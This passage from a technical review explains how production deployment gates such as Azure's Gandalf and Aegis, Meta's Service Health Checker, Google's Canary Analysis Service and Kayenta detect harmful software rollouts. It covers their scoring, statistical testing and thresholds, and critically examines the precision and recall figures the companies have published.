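The same fault signature can have different causes at different times. Suppose a bad rollout causes connection timeouts and engineers repair it. A week later, a different rollout causes timeouts too. The old rollout still has its votes, so it could take the blame while the new one continues. Gandalf prevents this by reducing a change's blame score as the change gets older. The multiplier is:

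decay factor = b × (e^−t − e^−90) ÷ (e^−1 − e^−90) + a

Here t is the age of the change, apparently in days, since the 90 is the maximum number of days that Azure monitors a rollout. Li and colleagues describe a factor that falls from 1 to 0.2, but with their values of b = 1 and a = 0.2, the formula starts at 1.2. Setting b to 0.8 gives the range they describe, so one of the published values is probably a mistake.

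When b is 0.8, the factor is 1 on day 1, 0.49 on day 2, 0.31 on day 3 and nearly 0.2 after a week. X's score of 35.5 would drop to about 11 by day 3, so a new change that scored 15.9 would rank above it. Because the factor never falls below 0.2, Gandalf can still trace a fault to an old change if no newer one fits the evidence.

This is important for latent faults, which appear only hours or days after the change that causes them. In one case, Azure was updating its network agent, a program that manages a server's network connections, in the canary regions. Servers began to crash 24 to 72 hours after they received the update. It had installed new network drivers, but its script had failed to update the firmware on one revision of the hardware, and the old firmware conflicted with the new drivers. Gandalf correctly traced the crashes to the network agent, although many other updates were under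 way in the same clusters.

The change that Gandalf identifies as the cause may only have triggered the fault. In the South France region, Gandalf stopped an update to the service that manages virtual disks. The defect came from another component and had no effect until the new disk service was deployed. Stopping the update limited the impact to three customer subscriptions, but the disk team could not have found the defect by searching its own code. Gandalf can also identify the wrong change when a fault is delayed. In one case, an agent update deleted a folder, and Gandalf attributed the fault to a later operating-system update that tried to use that folder.

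### From blame to "go" or "no-go"

A change can cause a real fault that is too small to justify stopping a rollout. For each change it blames for a fault, Gandalf measures the impact, including how many clusters, nodes and customers are affected. It then uses a Gaussian discriminant classifier to choose between "go" and "no-go".

A classifier of this kind learns from past rollouts labeled by whether they should have been stopped. It fits one bell-shaped distribution to the measurements from rollouts that should have been stopped and another to those from the rest. For a new rollout, it calculates which distribution makes the measurements more likely, usually adjusting for how common each outcome is. Gandalf's examples come from past deployments, with feedback from the teams that owned the components. The classifier replaces fixed limits such as "stop if more than 100 nodes fail", which would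 ignore how the measurements combine.

Engineers can also give each fault signature a weight from 0 to 100, with a default of 1. One team might reduce the weight of timeout errors to 0.01 because they often occur without a real problem. The virtual-disk team might set null-reference errors to 10 because they strongly suggest a code defect. Servers are expected to restart when they receive a new operating system, so engineers can set restarts to 0 for that rollout. Li and colleagues report that developers rarely use 0, because it removes the fault from the analysis.

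Developers usually change these weights after investigating a problem, so a weight often reflects a mistake Gandalf has already made. Between September 2018 and March 2019, 47% of fault signatures had a weight other than the default, but maintaining the weights took little work. Developers made four rounds of adjustments in that period, covering 18 signatures in total.

### A fast layer and a slow layer

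Gandalf has to stop an obviously bad change within minutes but also catch faults that take days to appear, so it runs two analyses of essentially the same telemetry. This arrangement is called a lambda architecture.

| | Fast layer | Slow layer |
|---|---|---|
| Faults it examines | One hour before and after each deployment on each node | A 30-day period |
| Data source | Kusto, a database for quick queries, with a delay of a few minutes | Cosmos, a store for very large volumes, with a delay of up to hours |
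| Analysis | Simple algorithms | More complex algorithms |
| How often it runs | Every 5 minutes | Every hour |
| Time to a decision | About 5 minutes | About 3 hours |

The fast layer covers the period in which, according to Li and colleagues, most catastrophic problems at Azure appear. Its database cannot efficiently run complex analyses on large volumes of data, and Gandalf analyzes more than 20 terabytes a day. The slow layer can run those analyses, but it has to wait for the data. Each layer processes only the data that has arrived since its last run and adds the result to earlier totals, so an interrupted job can resume without starting over. Microsoft's later description gives five-minute intervals for both layers, so the schedule may have changed since 2020.

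The two layers can produce different decisions, usually when the fast layer issues a "go" and the slow layer later issues a "no-go" because it has detected a latent fault. Microsoft describes this as intentional, since the slow layer has more evidence. After an early "go", Gandalf can still issue a "no-go" at any point in the 30 days if the impact grows large enough, but by then the change may have reached many more machines.

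Each of the two layers writes its results to its own table, and a web service makes both tables available to other programs. When a notification service finds a new "no-go", it writes the decision to a key-value store, a simple database that holds one value under each name. The deployment engine, the program that installs changes, monitors this store and stops the rollout when the value for that component changes to "no-go". Engineers can look up the same results on a web page, along with the affected nodes, the faults Gandalf found and how those faults changed after the deployment.

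The five minutes do not include the time a fault takes to appear. Even if Gandalf analyzed its data instantly, it would still need bake time to collect enough faults to distinguish a bad change from chance.

### Which parts of the algorithm matter

Li and colleagues tested what each part of the algorithm contributes by removing one part at a time and applying the rest to real Azure rollouts from 2018.

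| Part removed | Precision | Recall | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial score | Much lower (77% higher with the score than without it) | Lower | Many changes go out at about the same time, so timing alone implicates too many |
| Time decay | Fell by 58.8% | Fell by 12.7% | An old change takes the blame for a new one |
| Vetoes | Fell by 8.7% | No change | Ambient faults count against harmless changes |
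| Unequal weights for the time windows | Lower | No change | A sudden rise in faults gives several changes a high score |

The percentages could be percentage points or relative changes, and the difference is large for the spatial score. The overall precision for data-plane rollouts was 92.4%. If the complete algorithm had that precision here, precision without the spatial score would be about 52% if the percentages are relative changes and about 15% if they are percentage points. Either way, timing alone would be a poor basis for stopping changes at Azure.

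Li and colleagues also started with the temporal score alone and added the other parts in turn. The unequal weights and the vetoes improved precision only slightly until the team added the spatial score and the decay. This makes sense because vetoes rule out faults that were already present but cannot separate two changes that arrived just before a new fault.

The exact lengths of the time windows mattered less. Across six combinations of window lengths, recall did not change, and precision stayed about the same unless the two shortest windows became too long. The windows mainly give early faults more weight than late ones, and many combinations do that.

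The engineers' custom weights, based on their knowledge of which errors were important, had a much larger effect. In a separate test on control-plane rollouts from January to March 2019, Li and colleagues reset the weights of all new fault signatures to the default. Precision fell by 1.8%, but recall fell by 73.2%. If recall had been close to 100% before, Gandalf would have caught only about a quarter of the harmful changes without those weights. Resetting only the high weights or only the low ones had a similar effect.

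### Why not train a model on past rollouts?

Li and colleagues decided against tracing faults with supervised learning, in which a model learns from past rollouts that people have labeled good or bad, because the relationships it would learn keep changing. Azure's services, its customers' workloads and the ways components fail all change. A new version also contains new code, so its defects may not resemble those of earlier versions. For example, a model might learn that updates to the network agent tend to cause timeouts, and then miss one that causes crashes.

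Gandalf's votes and scores avoid this problem because they use only the times and places of the current faults and deployments, not a component's past behavior. The final classifier can use supervised learning because the criteria for its decision are more stable. Company policy determines how many affected customers justify a stop, regardless of which component failed or why. Good labels are also easier to collect for that decision.

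Li and colleagues found other standard methods insufficient as well. Anomaly detection can show that something is wrong but cannot identify which of several rollouts is responsible. Most correlation methods compared only the timing of events, which would have lowered precision, as the tests without the spatial score show. A dependency map would have helped to trace faults from one component to another, but Azure was growing too fast to keep such a map accurate at a reasonable cost.

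They also wanted release managers to understand each decision, and designed the steps to resemble an engineer's reasoning. An engineer who doubts that X is responsible can check the list of 47 nodes. A complex model trained on past rollouts might be more accurate, but its decisions would be harder to question.

### Faults that cross from one service to another

Gandalf's method works best when a change reaches many machines one after another. A data-plane update may reach millions of nodes, and each node can be compared before and after the update. Yan, Hsieh and colleagues (2022) point out in *Aegis* that control-plane services offer far fewer comparisons because Azure updates them by region, zone (a separate part of a region) or cluster. At that time Azure had about 50 public regions, each with three zones, and a couple of thousand clusters. If one region shows a fault after an update,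 there may be no other updated region to compare it with.

Aegis, an Azure system that some of Gandalf's designers helped build, traces such faults. Gandalf already covered part of the control plane, but Yan and colleagues wanted to find faults that began in one component and appeared in another. In December 2021, for example, a defective update to Azure's network service caused failures when customers tried to delete virtual machines. The errors appeared in the compute service, so a monitor that checked only the compute team's changes would not have found the cause.

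Looking at every team's changes creates a different problem, because almost every rise in faults follows some change. This is especially true in the canary regions, where eight control-plane components together averaged more than twice as many deployments a week as in production. Bad changes are therefore hardest to identify in the canary regions, where stopping them is least disruptive.

Aegis narrows the possible causes using engineers' knowledge of how Azure works. For example, the service that publishes virtual-machine images plays no part in deleting virtual machines, so Aegis should not attribute failed deletions to it. Aegis also matches faults and changes at different levels, such as a change to one zone and a fault measured across its region. A separate validation step removes matches with known explanations, such as a planned drill in which engineers cut the power. It also examines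 the call stacks of failed requests, which list the functions that were running when each request failed.

Aegis then estimates the change's harm to customers using a counterfactual model, which estimates what would have happened under different circumstances. The model learns from past data how the regions relate to one another and projects the change's effect onto regions that have not yet received it. Engineers can therefore see how much damage they would risk by continuing the rollout, whereas Gandalf's classifier accounts for only the damage so far.

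Yan and colleagues report that Aegis had precision and recall of around 80% on real control-plane deployments. These figures are lower than Gandalf's, but Aegis considers more possible causes, and the tests used different data. Aegis caught "several" bad changes in its first 12 months, so there were few cases to judge it by.

Other companies also consider how faults spread between services. *ChangeRCA* (2024) argues that earlier methods often blamed the wrong change because they ignored this spread. Its method ranked the defective change first in 85% of cases, using data from the messaging service WeChat and simulated faults. KL and colleagues explain that Meta's Service Health Checker uses past data to identify each service's most important dependencies, then runs their health checks too. Microsoft now includes dependencies in Brain's model of Azure, so it evidently considers a dependency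 map worth maintaining despite the difficulty that Gandalf's designers described.

### Ranked lists and language models

Much of the recent research addresses a slightly different task, helping an engineer find the responsible change after an incident has begun. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Root Cause Change Identification for Failures in Large-scale Online System*, tested a method on defective changes from WeChat. The responsible change was among its top three candidates in 80% of the WeChat cases and 84% of simulated ones. The analysis used 2.3 gigabytes of memory and took 28.6 seconds on average, which would be fast enough for an engineer to use during an incident.

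*MagmaScope*, a system at ByteDance, first does a simple ranking of thousands of recent changes by comparing their timing, dependencies and the wording of their descriptions with the incident. An agent based on a large language model then examines the most likely candidates in more detail. The agent can use messages engineers write while responding to the incident. A language model also rewrites the change descriptions in a standard form, since different teams may describe the same component differently.

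In a test on 55 emergency incidents, the responsible change was among MagmaScope's top five candidates in 74.7% of cases and its top ten in 89.8%. ByteDance has used the system for more than a year. A list of ten candidates helps an engineer who would otherwise search thousands of changes. A gate could not simply pause all ten, because that would usually stop nine harmless changes along with the harmful one. MagmaScope also starts its search from an incident, while a gate should ideally act before one occurs.

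Language models could help combine the detection and explanation of bad changes. In *Enhancing Interpretability in Software Change Management with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2025) propose a single system that detects a harmful change, sends the problem to the right team and identifies the cause. It converts measurements, logs and reports into text, looks up similar past cases, and writes out its reasoning. Engineers can mark each result as good or bad, and the system learns from their ratings. *A Multimodal Intelligent Change Assessment Framework for Microservice Systems* (2025) describes a similar approach and tests it on data from two systems made up of many small services.

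Sun and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on three industrial datasets, but their paper is an unfinished draft, so this claim needs confirmation. An engineer can recalculate Gandalf's scores from the fault records, but would have to check the language model's written reasoning against the telemetry, because a model can write a convincing explanation that does not match how it reached its answer.

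Reliable labels are still scarce for these systems. *MagmaScope*, like many other projects, avoids conventional supervised learning because too few past incidents have a confirmed cause. *MELODY* (2024) tries to work with fewer labels through semi-supervised learning, which uses partly labeled data. It also combines many measurements to judge each deployment as a whole, instead of raising a separate alarm for each measurement. *Identifying Bad Software Changes via Multimodal Anomaly Detection for Online Service Systems* (2021) likewise combines different types of telemetry. It includes a study of a large commercial bank, where bad changes caused about 50.4% of incidents.

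All of these methods can detect a harmful change only after it has done some harm. Li and colleagues suggested that predicting the quality of a rollout in advance would be even more valuable, but left this for future work. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* estimates the risk of each deployment at Prime Video from features of the edited code. Engineers there have had to stop all deployments during live events because they could not tell risky changes from safe ones. They could use these estimates to decide which changes need a longer bake time, but would still have to monitor the rollout for defects that appear only in production.

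## How does a gate compare changed machines with unchanged ones?

Gandalf's votes and vetoes compare each node only with its own past. A gate can instead compare the changed machines with a control group of similar machines that have not received the change, measured over the same period. An evening rise in traffic affects both groups and largely cancels out, so any remaining difference points to the change. *FIRE* (2026), a paper on running experiments that affect live systems, lists four systems that compare a new version with the old one during a limited rollout: Gandalf, Google's Canary Analysis Service, Meta's Conveyor, and Kayenta, which Google and Netflix built together.

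### Meta's Service Health Checker

At Meta, the Service Health Checker (SHC) compares changed machines with unchanged ones. An engineer who owns a service writes each health check as a short configuration file with a metric query, a threshold and a rule about when the check applies. KL and colleagues give the example of a service with checks on processor use, memory use and the rate of API exceptions (requests that end in an error).

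The engineer writes the query for the API exception rate as a template, with blanks for the machines to measure. Before a rollout moves from one phase to the next, the deployment system sends SHC a list of the machines that have the change. SHC fills in the blanks, once for those machines and once for a matching control group. The same check therefore works for a canary of 1% of machines and for a whole region, and the engineer does not need to know how the rollout is organized.

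The threshold determines whether the change passes or fails. A static threshold is a fixed limit, such as 90% for processor use or 1% for exceptions. A comparison threshold limits how far the changed machines may differ from the control group. Suppose a change raises exceptions from their usual 0.1% to 0.8%. The static limit of 1% would pass the change, but a comparison would show an eightfold increase. KL and colleagues found comparison thresholds better at catching slow faults and faults that depend on traffic, because daily and weekly cycles affect both groups. A service that runs on a single machine has no control group, so SHC compares it with an earlier period.

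Engineers can allow a fraction of the data points to fall outside the limits, so that one brief spike does not fail a change. They can also set a policy for missing data. If missing data counts as a pass, a change that crashes a service so badly that it stops reporting could get through. If it counts as a failure, a fault in the monitoring system can stop a harmless rollout. Meta lets the owner of each check choose, and its catalog of checks marks the lack of a policy as a defect.

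The last part, which Meta calls a workflow predicate, lists the phases in which the check runs. Some checks make sense only in production because the pre-production tier has too little traffic. Others skip the smallest canaries, where a few chance errors could decide the result. A fault that only a skipped check can detect therefore reaches a larger group of machines before it is caught.

If a check fails, most of Meta's production pipelines roll the change back. Some pause instead and call the engineer on duty. In both cases, the owner receives the name of the failing check, the measurement and a link to a dashboard that shows the rollout by phase and group. SHC currently treats a failure on a few machines the same way as a large failure across a region, but Meta is adding a measure of severity so that the response can differ.

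Every new service starts with default checks on processor and memory use, crashes and several kinds of error. Most owners never change them, so a poor default weakens the gate for much of the company. Before changing a check, owners can run the new version on 30 days of past measurements to see which incidents and false alarms it would have produced.

### Checks on other services and on what users receive

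SHC also runs the checks of dependencies, which it finds from correlations in past data. This requires no hand-drawn map, but two services can be correlated without either depending on the other, and a new dependency has little history.

Google's Canary Analysis Service (CAS) can instead follow the traffic from changed and unchanged machines. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) gives the example of an application with a front end, which users reach, and a back end that does work for it. CAS compares the changed front end with the unchanged one, and also compares the back-end machines that serve each. This shows the effect of the change more directly than a correlation does, but the two front ends must use separate back-end machines.

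SHC can also stop a rollout because of an SLI alone. A change may cause more user requests to fail while processor and memory use stay normal, and the SLI would show the failures. Google's *Canarying Releases* recommends SLIs as a starting point and warns against relying on processor use, which can rise without affecting anyone.

The gate has to calculate the SLI separately for each group. Google's guide describes a canary that receives 5% of the traffic and fails 20% of its requests. The service's overall error rate is then only 1%, which an engineer could mistake for ordinary noise.

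### Choosing the control group

Users of Kayenta, which is part of the open-source release platform Spinnaker, compare the canary with fresh copies of the old version that start at the same time and get the same amount of traffic. Spinnaker's guide *Best practices for configuring canary* advises against using all the machines still running the old version as the control group. A program that has just started has an empty cache (a store of recently used data) and uses memory differently from one that has run for weeks. Each group typically has three instances (running copies of the program), according to Kaul and Phillips in *Introducing Kayenta*.

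Comparing the same machines before and after a change is riskier. In an example from Google's guide, a Monday release would be compared with weekend traffic. Measuring over too long a period causes a similar problem. If a canary runs for 30 minutes but the gate measures errors over the past hour, half of that hour was before the change.

The comparison can miss a harmful change even when the control group is well matched. If the canary overloads a database that both groups use, both slow down and the difference between them stays small. Google therefore recommends absolute limits alongside the comparison. SHC's static thresholds can serve as these limits, although they miss many small faults.

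Engineers can test the comparison by running the same version in both groups. Google Cloud recommends these "A/A tests" to Kayenta users and says the canary should always pass them. But a statistical comparison will sometimes find a difference by chance, so repeated A/A tests are more useful for measuring how often the gate raises false alarms.

### How three gates reach a verdict

| | Service Health Checker | Canary Analysis Service | Kayenta's default method |
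|---|---|---|---|
| **Test for each measurement** | Limits set by engineers, either fixed or relative to the control group | Statistical tests, or rules that imitate a person comparing two graphs | Statistical test at 98% confidence |
| **Combining the results** | One failing check can stop the rollout | Any failed check fails the change | Weighted score from 0 to 100 |
| **Missing data** | Policy set for each check | "NONE" if CAS cannot reach a verdict | Ignored, counted as a failure, or replaced with zeros |
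| **Action** | Rollback, or a pause and a call to an engineer | The release tool decides what to do | Continue, ask a person, or roll back |

CAS evaluated hundreds of thousands of changes a day when Davidovič and Beyer described it. It needs at least five minutes of data and returns only PASS, FAIL or NONE. Its designers left out a confidence score because each release tool would have needed its own rules for acting on one. They also limited CAS to testing whether the canary is meaningfully worse than the control group, so it does not judge whether either group is healthy.

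Kayenta collects the measurements and passes them to a "judge", an interchangeable program that scores them. According to Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works*, the default judge uses the Mann-Whitney test, which ranks the values from both groups together and checks whether one group's values tend to rank higher. The judge flags a measurement only if the difference is statistically significant and exceeds size limits. In one of Spinnaker's examples, delays rise by 23%, above the 20% limit, but the canary still passes because the data is too noisy for the increase to be statistically significant.

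The judge then calculates the percentage of measurements that passed in each group of metrics and takes a weighted average of the groups. Spinnaker's suggested passing score is 95. If there is only one group, with 20 measurements, and one fails, the score is exactly 95 and the canary passes. Engineers can prevent this by marking an important measurement as critical, so that a large enough failure reduces the whole score to zero.

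Kayenta's treatment of missing data also depends on its settings. Spinnaker recommends replacing gaps in error counts with zeros, since a service without errors may report nothing. But a crashed canary may also report nothing, and the judge would then record zero errors. A canary fails automatically if half or more of its measurements lack data, but those filled with zeros do not count as missing. Engineers can catch a crashed canary by requiring data for another measurement that a working service always reports, such as the number of requests it handles.

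### What a canary can detect

The smallest harm a canary can reveal depends largely on how many requests it handles. Suppose a gate compares the error rate p₁ in the control group with the error rate p₂ in the canary. Each group needs approximately this many requests:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided significance level of 5%, so the test wrongly finds a difference for 5% of changes that have no effect. For a power of 80%, z₂ is 0.84, and the test detects 80% of real differences of the given size. Power is therefore the test's recall for harm of that size, and one in five such changes would pass.

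The table assumes a normal error rate of 0.1% and 100 requests a second in each group.

| Error rate in the canary | Requests needed in each group | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,060 | 11 seconds |
| 0.2% | 23,500 | 4 minutes |
| 0.15% | 78,400 | 13 minutes |
| 0.12% | 431,000 | 72 minutes |

A canary can reveal a severe fault almost immediately, but a small one takes much longer because halving the difference between changed and unchanged machines roughly quadruples the number of requests needed to detect it. At this rate of traffic, the five-minute minimum in CAS would be long enough to detect a doubling of errors but not a 50% increase.

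Many services have less traffic than this. A canary with 1% of the traffic gets 100 requests a second only if the whole service gets 10,000. If the service gets 1,000, detecting the rise to 0.12% takes about 12 hours. Google's guide advises running only one canary at a time and mentions teams that release 20 times a day, which would have at most 72 minutes for each canary. The wait also applies to every phase of a rollout. @Scale (2021), a conference site on large-scale engineering, describes a Meta release tool in which the length of a rollout grows with the number of phases multiplied by the bake time.

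A larger control group shortens the wait. With unlimited control requests, the canary would need about 235,000 requests to detect a rise to 0.12%, which would take 39 minutes instead of 72. But this would mean using long-running production machines as the control, which Spinnaker advises against, so engineers must choose between a larger control group and a better-matched one.

The formula assumes that requests are independent, so that one failure does not make another more likely. Real failures cluster, because a user whose request fails will often try again and one defective server can fail thousands of requests. If requests arrive in groups of 50 from the same user, with a correlation of 0.05 within each group, the number of requests needed grows by a factor of 1 + 49 × 0.05, or 3.45. Detecting a doubling then takes over 13 minutes instead of 4. A gate that does not account for clustering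 will underestimate random variation and raise more false alarms than its significance level suggests.

### Why repeated looks raise false alarms

A severe fault might be obvious after 10 seconds, so waiting 72 minutes to test the data once would be a poor way to run a gate. Engineers check early and often instead, but a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has that chance only if they use it once. Because error counts fluctuate, repeating the test every minute and stopping the rollout at the first significant result makes a false alarm more likely.

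*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that developers at Netflix repeatedly ran Kayenta's tests during a canary, although the tests were valid only if run once. The researchers simulated 100 comparisons in which both groups were identical and applied a 5% test after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 in each group. The Mann-Whitney test raised a false alarm in 57 of the 100 comparisons, and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test did so in 64. If each test were run only once per comparison, about 5 false alarms would be expected.

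A sequential test requires stronger evidence at each check than a one-time test would, which keeps the chance of a false alarm across all the checks below a chosen limit. Netflix's version compares whole distributions. For example, it measures play delay, the time between a viewer pressing play and the video starting. For each possible delay, the test calculates the share of videos in each group that started within that time, which gives a curve for each group. It then calculates a margin of error around both curves and reports a fault when the margins no longer overlap and the changed machines have the longer delays.

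For a single look, the margin around one curve is:

margin = √( ln(2 ÷ α) ÷ 2n )

Here n is the number of observations and α is the permitted chance of error. For continuous checking, Lindon and colleagues use a wider margin that Howard and Ramdas developed:

margin = 0.85 × √( [ln ln(e × n) + 0.8 × ln(1612 ÷ α)] ÷ n )

With 1,000 observations and α at 5%, the margin is 4.3 percentage points for a single look and 8.7 for continuous checking. Continuous checking needs about four times as much data to reach the narrower margin. In the simulation, the sequential test raised no false alarms, partly because it must limit them even if checking never ends.

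Comparing whole distributions also reveals faults that an average can hide. If a new version makes videos start slightly sooner for most viewers but much later for those with slow connections, the average delay may stay the same. Netflix's engineers consider this a serious fault because viewers with slow connections already wait the longest.

In a real canary, the test detected an increase in play delay after about 65 seconds. In another, a defect stopped videos from playing on several kinds of device. The test detected the fault in 11 seconds by examining the time between successful starts, which grows when fewer videos start. Lindon and colleagues estimate that the previous method would have taken at least 30 minutes in both cases. Netflix chose to publish these two successes, which came from a service with a great many viewers, so they show how fast the method can be but not how often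 it catches a harmful change.

The method takes much longer to approve a harmless change. If the two groups don't differ, the test could run forever, so developers choose a tolerance and let the release continue once any difference is almost certainly smaller than that. With a tolerance of one percentage point and a 5% error limit, the formula requires about 330,000 observations in each group, even if the groups look identical.

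*Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) shortens a streaming canary test by adjusting for other information that helps predict the result. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) covers faults that take time to appear, such as a program running out of memory, which may crash one device within minutes and another after hours. In data from a real canary test, its method found an increase in such crashes almost immediately.

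Lindon and colleagues' test for event counts assumes that the typical time between events stays constant, which is doubtful in a long test because viewing habits change over the day. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) instead compares each group's share of the events, so a rise or fall in both groups does not affect the comparison. The paper describes how engineers at a streaming company aborted a canary before a serious defect could reach all users.

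The choice of method should also depend partly on whether data arrives in batches or as a continuous stream. Schultzberg and Ankargren reach this conclusion in *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* by comparing several sequential tests in simulation.

### Why many checks raise false alarms

Even a gate that looks only once has a similar problem if it runs many checks. If each of 20 independent checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is:

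1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

If one failed check is enough to stop a rollout, this gate would stop nearly two thirds of harmless changes, or 98% if it repeated the checks in four phases. The actual figures would be lower because real checks overlap. For example, a slow service often has high processor use as well. Checks on dependencies add more chances of a false alarm.

The simplest correction is to divide the permitted 5% among the checks, so each of the 20 gets 0.25%. The chance of any false alarm then falls to just under 5%. But each check then requires stronger evidence, so detecting a doubling of the error rate in the earlier example would take about 44,700 requests in each group instead of 23,500.

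Kayenta instead uses a score, so a single false flag doesn't necessarily fail the canary. Suppose each of 20 measurements has a 2% chance of a false flag. The chance of at least one false flag is 33%, but the canary's score falls below 95 only if there are at least two, which has a 6% chance. A real fault that appears in only one measurement also passes, unless an engineer has marked that measurement as critical.

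Using fewer checks avoids part of the problem. Google's guide suggests ranking the measurements by how well they indicate harm to users and keeping no more than perhaps a dozen. It also suggests starting with the clearest signs of trouble, such as crashes and failed requests, while the canary is small. Later stages have more traffic, so they can support subtler checks.

### Thresholds learned from past rollouts

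Engineers have to set a threshold for every check and revise it as the service changes. CAS automates part of this by learning which checks normally fail. For each program, it counts how often each statistical test passed in earlier rollouts, giving more weight to recent rollouts and to rollouts in similar conditions. If a test's share of passes is below a set minimum, CAS ignores the test when it fails.

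For example, suppose a test allows a 1% difference between the groups and must normally pass 90% of the time. If it passed in only 70 of the last 100 comparable rollouts, CAS would treat a difference above 1% as ordinary behavior. A test that allows a 10% difference could still fail the change.

This method assumes that harmful behavior is rare. Davidovič and Beyer warn that if an engineer keeps retrying a harmful change, CAS eventually treats the harm as normal and stops reporting it. A new check with no usable history is also weak because CAS uses its most lenient setting.

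Meta is testing a more complex form of learning on about 5% of services, in a pilot described by KL and colleagues. A gradient-boosted model predicts the probability that a deployment will fail. The model consists of many small decision trees, built one after another so that each corrects some of the errors left by the earlier ones. Its inputs include the recent results of a service's checks, how much the service's measurements vary, the size of the deployment and the type of service. Meta aims to have thresholds adjust themselves as services change, with people still involved where a mistake would be serious.

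Meta can train the model on the records it already keeps to measure its checks. It reported a large fall in false positives during that measurement program. The records combine SHC's verdicts with what happened next. For instance, if engineers released the same change again after a rollback, this suggests that the rollback was unnecessary. The evidence is imperfect because an engineer may also retry a harmful change.

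In early results, the recommended thresholds reduced "threshold tightness" by 30% with no loss of recall, which suggests that many of Meta's thresholds are stricter than they need to be. But KL and colleagues do not say how many false stops the looser thresholds would prevent, how many harmful changes the test included, or how Meta chose the services. Meta has not yet put the recommendations into the tool that service owners use, so the pilot has not shown how the thresholds would perform in live rollouts. The recall figure also excludes any harm that nobody has traced to a change.

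## What do the claimed benefits rest on?

Microsoft and Meta claim that their systems prevent outages, speed up releases, warn customers sooner and spare engineers false alarms. Almost all of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Li and colleagues, writing about Gandalf, and KL and colleagues, writing about Meta's Service Health Checker (SHC), explain at least part of how they counted. Most of the figures for Brain come from two sets of slides, one by Chen (2024) and the other, *AIOps Unleashed*, for a keynote by Microsoft vice president Xu (2025). Neither set explains its method. Microsoft's July 2026 post on Brain describes most of the improvements without numbers.

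| Claim | Published result | Source and year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fewer outages** | No high-impact outage from a bad data-plane rollout | Li and colleagues, 2020 | Azure Compute's incidents in 2018 |
| | A "significant number" of incidents prevented each year | KL and colleagues, 2026 | No count given |
| **Faster release** | Rollout time cut by more than half | Li and colleagues, 2020 | Before and after, 14 deployments |
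| | Deployment velocity up about 4 times | Chen, 2024 | Not stated |
| **Faster notices** | Time to notify customers down 58% | Chen, 2024; Xu, 2025 | Not stated |
| | Time to notify improved "materially" | Microsoft, 2026 | Automatic against manual notices, no figure |
| **Faster repair** | Time to mitigate down 72%, later 45% | Chen, 2024; Xu, 2025 | Not stated |
| **Less noise** | Incident noise down 25% | Chen, 2024; Xu, 2025 | Not stated |
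| | False positives down from 12.1% to 2.7% | KL and colleagues, 2026 | Labeled verdicts, with a check of 500 failures |

### Gandalf's recall

Li and colleagues report that Gandalf had 100% recall for data-plane rollouts, meaning that no bad rollout caused a high-impact outage (severity 0 to 2) in Azure Compute, which runs Azure's virtual machines. Over the same period, Gandalf caught 155 critical failures early, and its precision was 92.4%. The paper describes the period as eight months but dates it from January to November 2018, which is longer.

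This definition of recall is narrower than the usual one. If Gandalf approved a change that then slowed some customers' machines, it would count as a miss only if the incident was severe enough. The 155 failures counted as catches did not have to meet that threshold, and some might never have grown into a high-impact outage. Azure's staged rollouts, component watchdogs and engineers also keep many faults small, so they deserve part of the credit for the absence of severe outages.

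For control-plane rollouts, the published figures are 94.9% precision and 99.8% recall. Here the paper also gives the counts. Gandalf made decisions on more than 1,200 deployments to individual regions and filed 39 incidents, of which 2 were false alarms. It missed 2 real problems, one because of incomplete logs and the other because of a generic error message. Counting by incident gives:

precision = 37 ÷ 39 = 94.9%

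recall = 37 ÷ (37 + 2) = 94.9%

The calculated precision and recall are equal because Gandalf had as many misses as false alarms. The precision matches the published figure, but the recall does not. The published recall of 99.8% probably comes from dividing the two misses by all 1,200 deployments, which gives a miss rate of about 0.2%. Li and colleagues do not show their calculation, so this is an inference. But with two misses, a true recall of 99.8% would require about 1,000 harmful deployments. Even if each incident covered several regions, most of the 1,200 deployments would have to be harmful.

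At a recall of 99.8%, one harmful change in 500 gets through, compared with about one in 20 at 94.9%. The lower figure is uncertain because it is based on only 39 real problems. If those were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 83% to 99%.

The true recall could be even lower, because the two misses are only the ones that engineers found. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025), which draws on experience at Meta, describes the same limit for software tests, where the faults that reach production give only a minimum count of those the tests missed.

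Li and colleagues write in their conclusion that Gandalf blocked 99.2% of bad rollouts before they entered production. The underlying chart covers only the issues that Gandalf detected in data-plane rollouts, so the total excludes any harmful rollouts it approved. The figure therefore shows how early Gandalf stops the rollouts it catches. Most of its false alarms also come in these early stages.

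The evidence on speed is a comparison of average rollout times for 14 deployments before and after Gandalf. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to fewer emails and approvals between teams. That is plausible, but the comparison also includes the effect of anything else Azure changed in the meantime. Chen later put the improvement in "velocity" at about four times but gave no starting date, and the term could refer to the length of each rollout or the number of rollouts.

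By 2021, many Azure services had come to treat Gandalf as the default baseline for validating releases, according to Microsoft Azure's *Advancing safe deployment with AIOps*. The post contains no new accuracy figures. Gandalf's wide use suggests that engineers find it helpful, but they could find it helpful without knowing how many harmful changes it misses.

### Brain's missing method

Chen's slides list a detection precision of 98.83% and a recall of 98.26% for Brain. The slides omit what counts as a detection, which services and dates the figures cover, and who decided whether each verdict was right. The last omission matters because Chen lists the lack of an agreed ground truth among Brain's difficulties.

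These figures are also hard to interpret because faults are rare. At Chen's ratio of one abnormal sample to 10,000 normal ones, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of normal samples would raise about 100 false alarms for every real fault, so its precision would be about 1%. To reach Chen's figures at that ratio, Brain could wrongly flag only about one normal sample in 860,000.

Brain might achieve this by requiring several signals to agree. But Chen may have counted whole incidents, or only the alerts left after filtering, which would be a less demanding test. For comparison, Warden, the Microsoft detector with a published method, had a recall of about 58% at a precision above 90%. This comparison shows how much Chen's figures depend on the missing definitions, but it doesn't show that they are wrong, because the two systems may have faced different tasks.

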